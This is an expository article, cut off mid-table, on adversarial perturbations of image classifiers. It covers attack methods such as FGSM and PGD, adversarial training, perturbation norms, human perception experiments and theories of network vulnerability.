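# Human insensitivity to adversarial perturbations and its use in designing robust vision models

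## What an adversarial perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed using a model and intended to change that model's output. In the best-known cases, an attacker slightly changes each pixel of a photograph that a neural network labels correctly, and the network then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. A person comparing the two versions sees no difference, or notices faint graininess but still names the same object. Vision scientists study this difference between people and networks to learn how brains and networks process images. Engineers treat human vision as evidence that a more robust classifier is possible, and some try to build one by imitating human vision. Both groups need to know what changed in the image, by how much, and what question the person was asked.

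Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started this line of research with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a small change to each that turned the label into "ostrich". The paper prints the changes at ten times their real strength, because at real strength a reader can hardly tell the altered photograph from the original. Across 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so the average change was less than two steps.

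The effect of a perturbation depends on which values go up and which go down, as well as on its size. The same paper compares adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An adversarial perturbation averaging 0.058 raised a small network's error rate to 100%. Random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors in that network, and noise of strength 0.3 caused 5%. Random noise almost never produces a harmful combination of changes, so an attacker has to calculate one.

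### How an attacker finds the perturbation

An image classifier takes in the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel and returns a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters to lower the loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low probability. The calculation that shows how to adjust each parameter also works for the pixels. It gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall as each pixel value increases. An attacker can use the gradient to change all the pixel values at once, each in the direction that increases the loss.

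An untargeted attack pushes the network away from the correct label and accepts any wrong one. A targeted attack pushes it towards a label chosen in advance, like the ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version as a search for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the classifier $f$ return the label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

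The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between black and white. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label $l$, and searched for a weight at which the label changed.

Most later work turns the problem round. The attacker fixes a budget ε, the largest perturbation size allowed, and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the quickest recipe, the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step in which every value moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

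$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss, θ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label.

One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many small steps:

1. Add to every pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss at this point.
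3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or that has gone below black or above white. Return to step 2.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

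where $L$ is the loss, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the pulling back, or projection, of step 4. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label in place of $y$ and goes down the slope instead of up. When the budget limits overall length and not each value, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation once it grows too long. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran this version for between 200 and 2,000 steps, depending on the budget.

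PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, so a network's robust accuracy (the share of test images it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget) can only overstate its true robustness. For this reason evaluators usually run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench reports the results. One of the four needs no gradients (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*), which helps expose gradient masking, where a network appears robust because it obstructs the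 attack's search, even though perturbations that fool it still exist.

### Training against the attack

The same search can serve as a defence. Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed images that the procedure recomputes against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

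The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each image $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images, with the loss averaged over the data $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, PGD perturbs a batch of images against the current parameters, training updates the parameters to reduce the loss on those images, and the two steps repeat with the next batch. From here on, "robust network" means one trained this way, and "ordinary network" means one trained without any defence.

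The quality of the inner attack matters a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean images and one-step perturbations, and the error rate on one-step perturbations of MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network can fit the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces and still have no defence against PGD. They trained on PGD perturbations instead. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, they allowed each value to move by up to 8/255 and took seven steps of 2/255. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula with ten steps, and its best network reached 74% accuracy against AutoAttack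 at the same 8/255 budget.

### Two measures of size

Everything above depends on $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that count as small. The two most common definitions use the L∞ norm and the L2 norm. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, written here as a fraction of 255. The L2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

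Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ norm by the precision of image files. A file with 8 bits per value discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. In their famous example, the network GoogLeNet mislabels a panda after a perturbation about the size of the smallest stored step. The customary budget for CIFAR-10 is eight such steps, which the precision argument does not cover. Whether 8/255 is a fair proxy for what people would not notice is a separate, empirical question.

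For a perturbation δ of an image with $D$ values, the two norms constrain each other:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{D}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The L2 length reaches its upper limit when every value changes by the full amount, and L∞ attacks come close to that. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, the usual input size for networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. Multiplying an even L∞ change by 388 therefore gives its L2 length. For a change of 8/255 in every value, this is 0.0314 × 388, or about 12.2.

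| Change to a 224×224 colour image | Largest change to one value | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1/255 | 1/255 | 1.5 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 255/255 | 1.73 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 8/255 | 12.2 |
| An L2 budget of 30, spread evenly | about 20/255 | 30 |
| Every value moves by 32/255 | 32/255 | 48.7 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (Gaziv and colleagues) | varies | about 130 |
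| An all-black image becomes all white | 255/255 | 388 |

The two norms permit different perturbations even after this conversion. An L2 bound of 30 allows a faint change of 20/255 everywhere, but it also allows 300 pixels to turn from black to white, enough for an easily visible solid block of about 17 by 17 pixels. An L∞ bound of 20/255 does not allow the block. An L2 figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the image size. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of only 1.7, because the image has 3,072 values rather than 150,528.

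### Missing the change, and seeing it without changing one's mind

The claim that people barely register adversarial perturbations can mean either that they don't detect the change or that they see it clearly but still put the object in the same category. Different experiments test these two possibilities, and their results differ even at fairly small perturbation budgets.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested whether people could detect perturbations with an L2 norm of 1. Fifty online participants saw two images in quick succession, each for a tenth of a second, and reported whether they were identical. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same people scored 97.4% on pairs of plainly different pictures, so inattention does not explain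 the result.

Redgrave and Czajka tested a wider range of sizes. They showed 330 people photographs of birds, some clean and some perturbed within an L∞ bound of 1, 2, 4 or 8/255, and asked whether each one had been altered. Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255, which fits the result of Guo and colleagues at a similar size (L2 norms of at most 1.5 and 1, respectively). At 4/255 most answers were correct, and at 8/255 more than 80% were. Participants knew that some images were perturbed and had seen examples beforehand, so a casual viewer would probably catch fewer. Two ordinary networks in the study named the bird species correctly in 74% and 77% of clean photographs, but in only 0.15% and 0.05% of photographs perturbed at 1/255.

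People can still categorise images correctly under much larger perturbations. In an early test, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) showed original and altered MNIST digits to 349 people. Below a distortion of 14.29% (the share of pixels altered, not one of the norms above), participants named about 90% of the digits correctly, slightly fewer than for unaltered ones. Above it, they named 71% correctly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose a perturbation of 32/255 because people could notice it on the screen but, given unlimited time, would still name the same animal or vegetable. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) similarly describe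 the usual L∞ limit as one at which people can often detect the change but the signal from the original object stays dominant.

Elsayed and colleagues also object to defining adversarial images as imperceptible. Under that definition, no image could be adversarial for humans, because a person who changes their answer has perceived something. In their experiment, a mistake is any label that differs from the one people gave the clean image.

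The two senses also call for different explanations. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) argue that people may miss tiny perturbations simply because the eye, or even the display, lacks the necessary resolution and contrast sensitivity. In that case, the failure is not evidence about how people recognise objects. A network has no such limit because it reads every value exactly. Comparisons of object recognition are more informative at budgets where people can see the perturbation and still keep their answer. Security also gives little reason to require invisible perturbations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case.

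### Why people and networks do not face the same test

Researchers measure a network's robust accuracy with a white-box attack, which is computed with full access to the network. They can't run such an attack on a person, because PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and an experimenter can't read that gradient from a brain. An experimenter could try to estimate it by changing one colour value at a time and recording the person's answers, but a single step on a 224×224 colour image would take 150,528 trials, or about 84 hours at two seconds each. The answers would also provide almost no information, since changing one value almost never alters what a person says. More efficient searches need fewer trials, but still far more than a person can complete for one image.

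Every perturbation in the human experiments is a transfer attack, because the experimenter computes it on a network and then shows it to people. Attacks do transfer between networks, which is why the idea seemed worth trying on humans, but they lose much of their strength. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against a seven-step white-box PGD attack at 8/255. When they computed the same attack on a separately trained robust copy, the score rose to 64.2%. When they computed it on a copy trained only on clean images, the score was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% for unperturbed images. The 86.0% result alone would make the network look nearly immune.

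Human participants are in a similar position to the target in the last test, but are probably better protected. The copies had the same architecture and training data as the target, and no network shares these with a human brain.

Guo and colleagues found in monkeys that perturbations of the same size can have a much larger effect when they are computed on a better model of the target. They recorded from inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate visual pathway for object recognition, and fitted a network to the recordings. They then computed perturbations on that network, showed them to the animal, and used the new recordings to improve the fit. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of perturbations with an L2 norm of 1 on the neurons grew 2.7-fold. The researchers therefore treat even the last day's figure as a lower bound.

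Gaziv and colleagues reduce the imbalance by comparing people with a second network of the same type as the one under attack but trained from a different random start, so that both face a transfer attack. The second network is still much more similar to the first than a person is, and the researchers also present their human results as lower bounds. A perturbation that changes people's answers proves that they are sensitive at that budget, but one that doesn't may only mean that the network it came from was a poor model of human vision.

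## Theories of why networks react to changes people ignore

The limits of transfer attacks don't explain why networks react so strongly to small perturbations, or settle whether people have similar weaknesses that no one can find. Theorists have looked for the cause in the summing of many inputs, the training data, the ordinary mistakes every classifier makes, and the limited size of networks, and each explanation implies something different about people.

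### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label from the total, or score. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. If no value may move by more than ε, each one contributes most when it moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The largest possible change is therefore

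$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i w_i\eta_i \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

Random noise that moves every value up or down by ε has a much smaller effect, because most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If all $n$ weights have the same size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon mn$ and the noise typically shifts it by $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, so the attack is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective. For a 224×224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528 and the ratio is about 388. Unequal weights make this ratio smaller, but it still tends to grow with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

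The ratio compares the attack with noise, not with the image's own score, so it doesn't guarantee that the label will flip. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with logistic regression, a linear method, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits in which every pixel value had moved by 0.25 in the harmful direction. People can still read digits altered this much, and the perturbation, which is the pattern of the weights' signs, looks to them unrelated to 3s and 7s. Training on random noise gave a deep network almost no protection, as the cancellation argument would suggest. A network trained with random ±ε changes mislabelled 86.2% of one-step adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without them.

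Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on networks that are exactly linear within small regions of image space and change slope at the borders. An image and its one-step adversarial version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation, and it does refute the strict version of the theory, in which both images lie in one linear region. But the slope may change only slightly at each border, and the effects of many small pixel changes can still add up as long as the slope keeps roughly the same direction.

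This arithmetic is not specific to networks. A person whose visual system summed weak evidence from many points would also be vulnerable, but to a pattern matched to that person's own weights. A pattern matched to a network's weights would affect the person much as random noise does, unless the two sets of weights were similar. The linear account therefore predicts that people will mostly ignore perturbations made for a network, but it does not predict that they are robust to perturbations matched to their own visual systems.

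### Useful patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ:

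$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images but becomes unreliable under small adversarial perturbations. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pairs and tested it on clean, correctly labelled photographs.

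| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Each image perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each class perturbed towards one fixed other class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so the new network must have learned from whatever the perturbations added. With fixed targets, the visible objects are consistently matched to the wrong labels (every dog is labeled a cat, for example), and the network still did far better than chance on clean images.

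Another experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same response as the original in a robust network's last internal layer. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network that was fairly accurate on both clean and perturbed photographs. When the researchers used an ordinary network to adjust the images instead, the trained network had almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain the right features.

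The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that attacks transferred most often to those that had learned most from the relabelled images.

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduced a set of replies in the online journal *Distill* with *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, and estimated that these could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random targets. That leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, and leakage is a less natural explanation when the targets are fixed, because the obvious robust features would then lead to wrong predictions. Goh's other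 reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), pointed out that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers contrived cases, such as a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues answered that networks trained on such features would not have done well on clean photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A network trained on them does not learn to classify clean images well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. They claim that non-robust features are enough to produce adversarial images, not that every adversarial image depends on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction between adversarial images that use non-robust features and "adversarial bugs" that don't.

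Later work tests how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether they help networks trained to do something other than predict labels. According to the summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), they are shortcuts that are useful only in supervised training. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks outperform ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks on these images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling procedure on medical images, which would look to a radiologist like unchanged scans with the wrong labels.

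Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes count as small. If people don't use non-robust features, reversing those features should not change their answers, even when they have to guess. A robust network relies less on those features, so a perturbation that fools it should be more likely to alter something people do use.

### Patterns that people can read

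The relabelling experiment assumes that a perturbation means nothing to people. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) challenged this assumption in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They suspected that each network's perturbation contains part of a recognisable pattern, hidden under noise peculiar to that network. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, made ten slightly noisy copies of each, and used each of 270 networks to generate a perturbation for every copy. Averaging the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph should cancel the noise and combine the parts of the pattern.

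The averaged perturbations looked like the photographed objects. Participants saw only the perturbation, rescaled to make it visible, and picked a name from the 20 classes. For a multi-step gradient attack similar to PGD, they named the object in the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A network outside the 270 identified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of the single-network ones, which is about chance. The researchers did not test people on single-network perturbations.

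In untargeted attacks, the pattern is a negative of the object, and adding it to the photograph lowers the object's contrast. Menn and colleagues call this masking. In targeted attacks, the perturbation adds parts of the new class, which they call generation. A hen, for example, gains a larger, redder crest and looks more like a cock. Generation shows up clearly only between similar classes. A car can be turned into a snake in many ways, so the perturbations for different networks add different things, and their average shows little.

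The patterns that people can recognize also cause much of the drop in accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. When each pixel value changed by 0.02 (about 5/255), perturbations from a single network lowered accuracy to 63.3%, and averaged perturbations lowered it to 13.2%. Averaged perturbations confined to the object lowered it to between 32.2% and 37.0%. Those confined to the background lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background covered more of the image.

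These results weaken the case for a sharp division between the features people use and those that fool networks. Masking acts on the same shapes that people rely on, but it need not change a person's answer, because a dog with slightly less contrast is still plainly a dog. Menn and colleagues also suggest that the perturbations may contain recognisable features of the new class, which would partly explain the relabelling result. This resembles Goh's leakage argument, but the evidence for it is thin, because Menn and colleagues' examples of generation involve closely related classes, whereas Ilyas and colleagues chose many targets at random. The work also suggests that a perturbation computed on many networks should affect people more than one of the same size computed on a single network.

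### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that small adversarial perturbations need no special cause if a classifier makes even occasional mistakes on noisy images. Suppose an experimenter adds Gaussian noise to an image, drawing a separate random amount for each value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.1. A linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy versions. All its errors lie beyond a flat boundary, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.1, and such a number exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The distance to the boundary must then be

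$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) = 0.1\times 2.33 \approx 0.23,$$

where μ is the error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise as a whole is far longer. Its L2 norm is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39 for a 224×224 colour image. The classifier withstands 99% of random changes of length 39, but a change about 170 times shorter defeats it if it points the right way.

Networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. For one panda photograph, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An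 untargeted attack on the same photograph found another wrong label, "indri", at only 0.024, so the formula can miss closer errors with other labels. Still, adversarial training and training on noisy images each improved both accuracy in noise and the distance to the nearest error. However, one robust MNIST network resisted small perturbations but was no more accurate on noisy images.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to boundaries of any shape. If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem does not guarantee this for the clean image.

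Because the inequality depends only on the error rate, it applies to any imperfect classifier, including a person, that gives each image a fixed answer. People's answers vary, so an experimenter might count an image as an error when a person usually mislabels it. Greater accuracy helps little. Even if a classifier mislabels only one noisy image in a million, half of the noisy images are within an L2 distance of 0.48 of an error. Guo and colleagues' participants could not detect perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, about twice that distance. So if people make even very rare mistakes in this noise, some changes too small for them to notice should alter their answers to noisy photographs.

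A person and a network could still both have errors close to most noisy images without sharing any, because the inequality depends on how common errors are, not on where they lie. For example, two linear classifiers could each have a 1% error rate, with boundaries facing in random directions. In 150,528 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/388. A step of 0.23 that takes an image to one classifier's boundary therefore moves it only about 0.0006 towards the other's.

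*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect large differences in where the errors lie. The images that a network confidently assigns to a class form a set with orders of magnitude more dimensions than the natural images people assign to it. Because the network's set extends in so many directions, it is likely to pass close to photographs of other things. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since it leaves out the sketches and noisy photographs that people also recognise.

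### Limited capacity

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network must be to fit its training data without reacting sharply to small changes. They measure sharpness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in output and the L2 norm of the input change that caused it. For $n$ training examples with $d$ values each and a network with $p$ parameters, they prove that a fit closer than the random noise in the labels should allow requires, up to smaller factors,

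$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A network with about $n$ parameters may fit the data, but only with $L$ around $\sqrt{d}$. A smooth fit, with $L$ near 1, takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all of them. The chance that such a function fits $n$ random labels of +1 or −1 is therefore at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. The chance that at least one of $N$ candidate functions fits is at most $N$ times larger, and $\log N$ is roughly $p$ for a network with $p$ parameters. A fit is thus very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the theorem's three assumptions, including isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, such as networks with several outputs.

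Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks in a passage they call highly speculative. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST and 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet, the latter roughly a hundred times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had. These figures depend on a guess about how many dimensions the images really occupy. Under the law, size is also necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and a function with a high Lipschitz constant is steep somewhere but not necessarily near real photographs. Neither $n$ nor $p$ has an obvious value for a person, so the theorem at most suggests that people's robustness might come from scale alone.

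Another line of work looks at how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers often treat each feature inside a network as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, so if it represents more features than that, some must overlap. This is superposition, and it is common: ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using a layer of 512 units. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading feature $j$ from the layer's activity $h$ gives

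$$v_j^{\top}h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference adds up in the same direction, so the accumulation argument also applies inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units and varied how rarely each feature appeared, since rare features encourage overlap. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition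 directly in ResNet-18, but they found that the activity of robust versions was easier to break down into separate features, and inferred that these versions have less overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that untested confounds limit what such indirect measures can establish.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best perturbation for small linear networks and compared it with the one PGD found. With 90 classes represented in 30 dimensions, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0 for random perturbations. This match can't show that superposition is the cause, because the same formula holds for a linear network without overlapping features. Their result on transfer is more informative. As separately trained networks arranged their features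 more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features from a network. The network then has fewer features to store, so they overlap less. On average, the removed features had caused more interference than those that remained.

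If brains also store overlapping features, people would be vulnerable to interference between those features too. But a perturbation designed to fool a network would cause this interference in people only to the extent that the network and the brain arrange their features similarly.

### Predictions that human experiments can test

A forced-choice task, in which participants must pick one of a few given answers, can reveal effects too weak to change what people would normally say. Suppose participants see a photograph perturbed towards "cat" and must choose between "cat" and another class that is just as unlike the object shown. If the perturbation changed only features that people never use, they would choose each answer equally often. A consistent preference for "cat" would rule out that strict version of the non-robust-features theory. Experimenters have found such biases, even with perturbations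 made on ordinary networks. But a bias alone isn't enough to determine which theory is right, since the linear and superposition accounts also allow for a bias if people and networks are partly alike.

Researchers can distinguish the theories better by changing which networks they use to compute the perturbation while keeping its size the same. If Menn and colleagues are right, the perturbation should affect people more when more networks are used to compute it. The non-robust-features theory predicts a larger effect when the source network is robust. On the superposition account, the effect should depend on how closely the source network's internal arrangement resembles the brain's, even among ordinary networks.

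The noise argument is only partly testable. Experimenters can measure how often people mislabel images in Gaussian noise and use the inequality to calculate how close errors must be to a typical noisy photograph. But they can't produce such an error on demand without a white-box attack. If a perturbation of the same size made for a network failed to fool a person, that wouldn't count against the prediction, because the person's errors may lie in entirely different directions.

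## What human vision does with small, fine-grained changes

The eye has limited resolution, and the responses of visual neurons vary from moment to moment, so a small perturbation may be lost before it can affect recognition. Vision scientists have measured these limits for decades, so we can estimate whether a person could see a given perturbation at all. That question comes before the one the theories concern, whether people and networks use the same features.

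### How much contrast people need

Vision scientists describe a faint pattern of light and dark stripes by its contrast and its spatial frequency. Contrast compares the brightest and darkest parts:

$$C=\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}+L_{\min}},$$

where $L$ is luminance, the physical intensity of the light. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of visual angle, so fine stripes have a high frequency. The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which a person reliably detects the pattern. Contrast sensitivity is its inverse, so a threshold of 1% means a sensitivity of 100.

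The contrast sensitivity function gives a person's sensitivity to contrast at each spatial frequency. It peaks at middle frequencies and falls on both sides. Kwak, Lu and Carrasco (2024), in *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle*, call it the window of visibility because people can see only patterns that fall inside it. The window changes with the pattern's size, color and flicker, and with the brightness of the background. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, used data from 18 studies to model all of these effects together.

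Even a very high-contrast pattern disappears at high enough frequencies. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) measured this limit in *Resolution limit of the eye* by sliding a display towards and away from 18 observers. The average was 94 pixels per degree, well above the 60 that standard 20/20 vision implies. One cycle takes at least two pixels, so this is 47 cycles per degree. The limit was similar for red-green patterns (89 pixels per degree) but much lower for yellow-violet ones (53). Attackers change the red, green and blue values separately, so part of a perturbation is made up of color differences that people resolve less well.

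### A change of 8/255 on plain grey

Pixel values are not proportional to light. On a typical display, luminance rises roughly as the pixel value to the power of 2.2, a relationship called display gamma. Suppose a pattern alternates between 8 steps above and 8 steps below a mid-grey of 128. As a share of the display's maximum, its luminance alternates between

$$\left(\tfrac{136}{255}\right)^{2.2}\approx 0.2508 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\tfrac{120}{255}\right)^{2.2}\approx 0.1905,$$

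which gives a contrast of 0.0603/0.4413, or about 13.7%. Ignoring gamma would give 8/128, or 6.3%, less than half the true figure. A change of ±1/255 has a contrast of about 1.7%. Room light reflecting off the screen lowers all these values somewhat.

For coarse patterns, the Pelli-Robson eye chart provides a threshold. It has large letters that get fainter down the chart, and *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* puts their spatial frequency at 0.5 to 1 cycle per degree. A normal score is 2.0 on a logarithmic scale, according to *Assessing the impact of glazing and window shade systems on view clarity*, which corresponds to a threshold of 1%. For finer patterns, a simple formula from *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* gives relative sensitivity at ω cycles per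 degree:

$$H(\omega)=(0.31+0.69\,\omega)\,e^{-0.29\,\omega}.$$

Setting the threshold to 1% at 1 cycle per degree gives these estimates:

| Cycles per degree | Estimated threshold | ±8/255 (13.7% contrast) | ±1/255 (1.7% contrast) |
|---|---|---|---|
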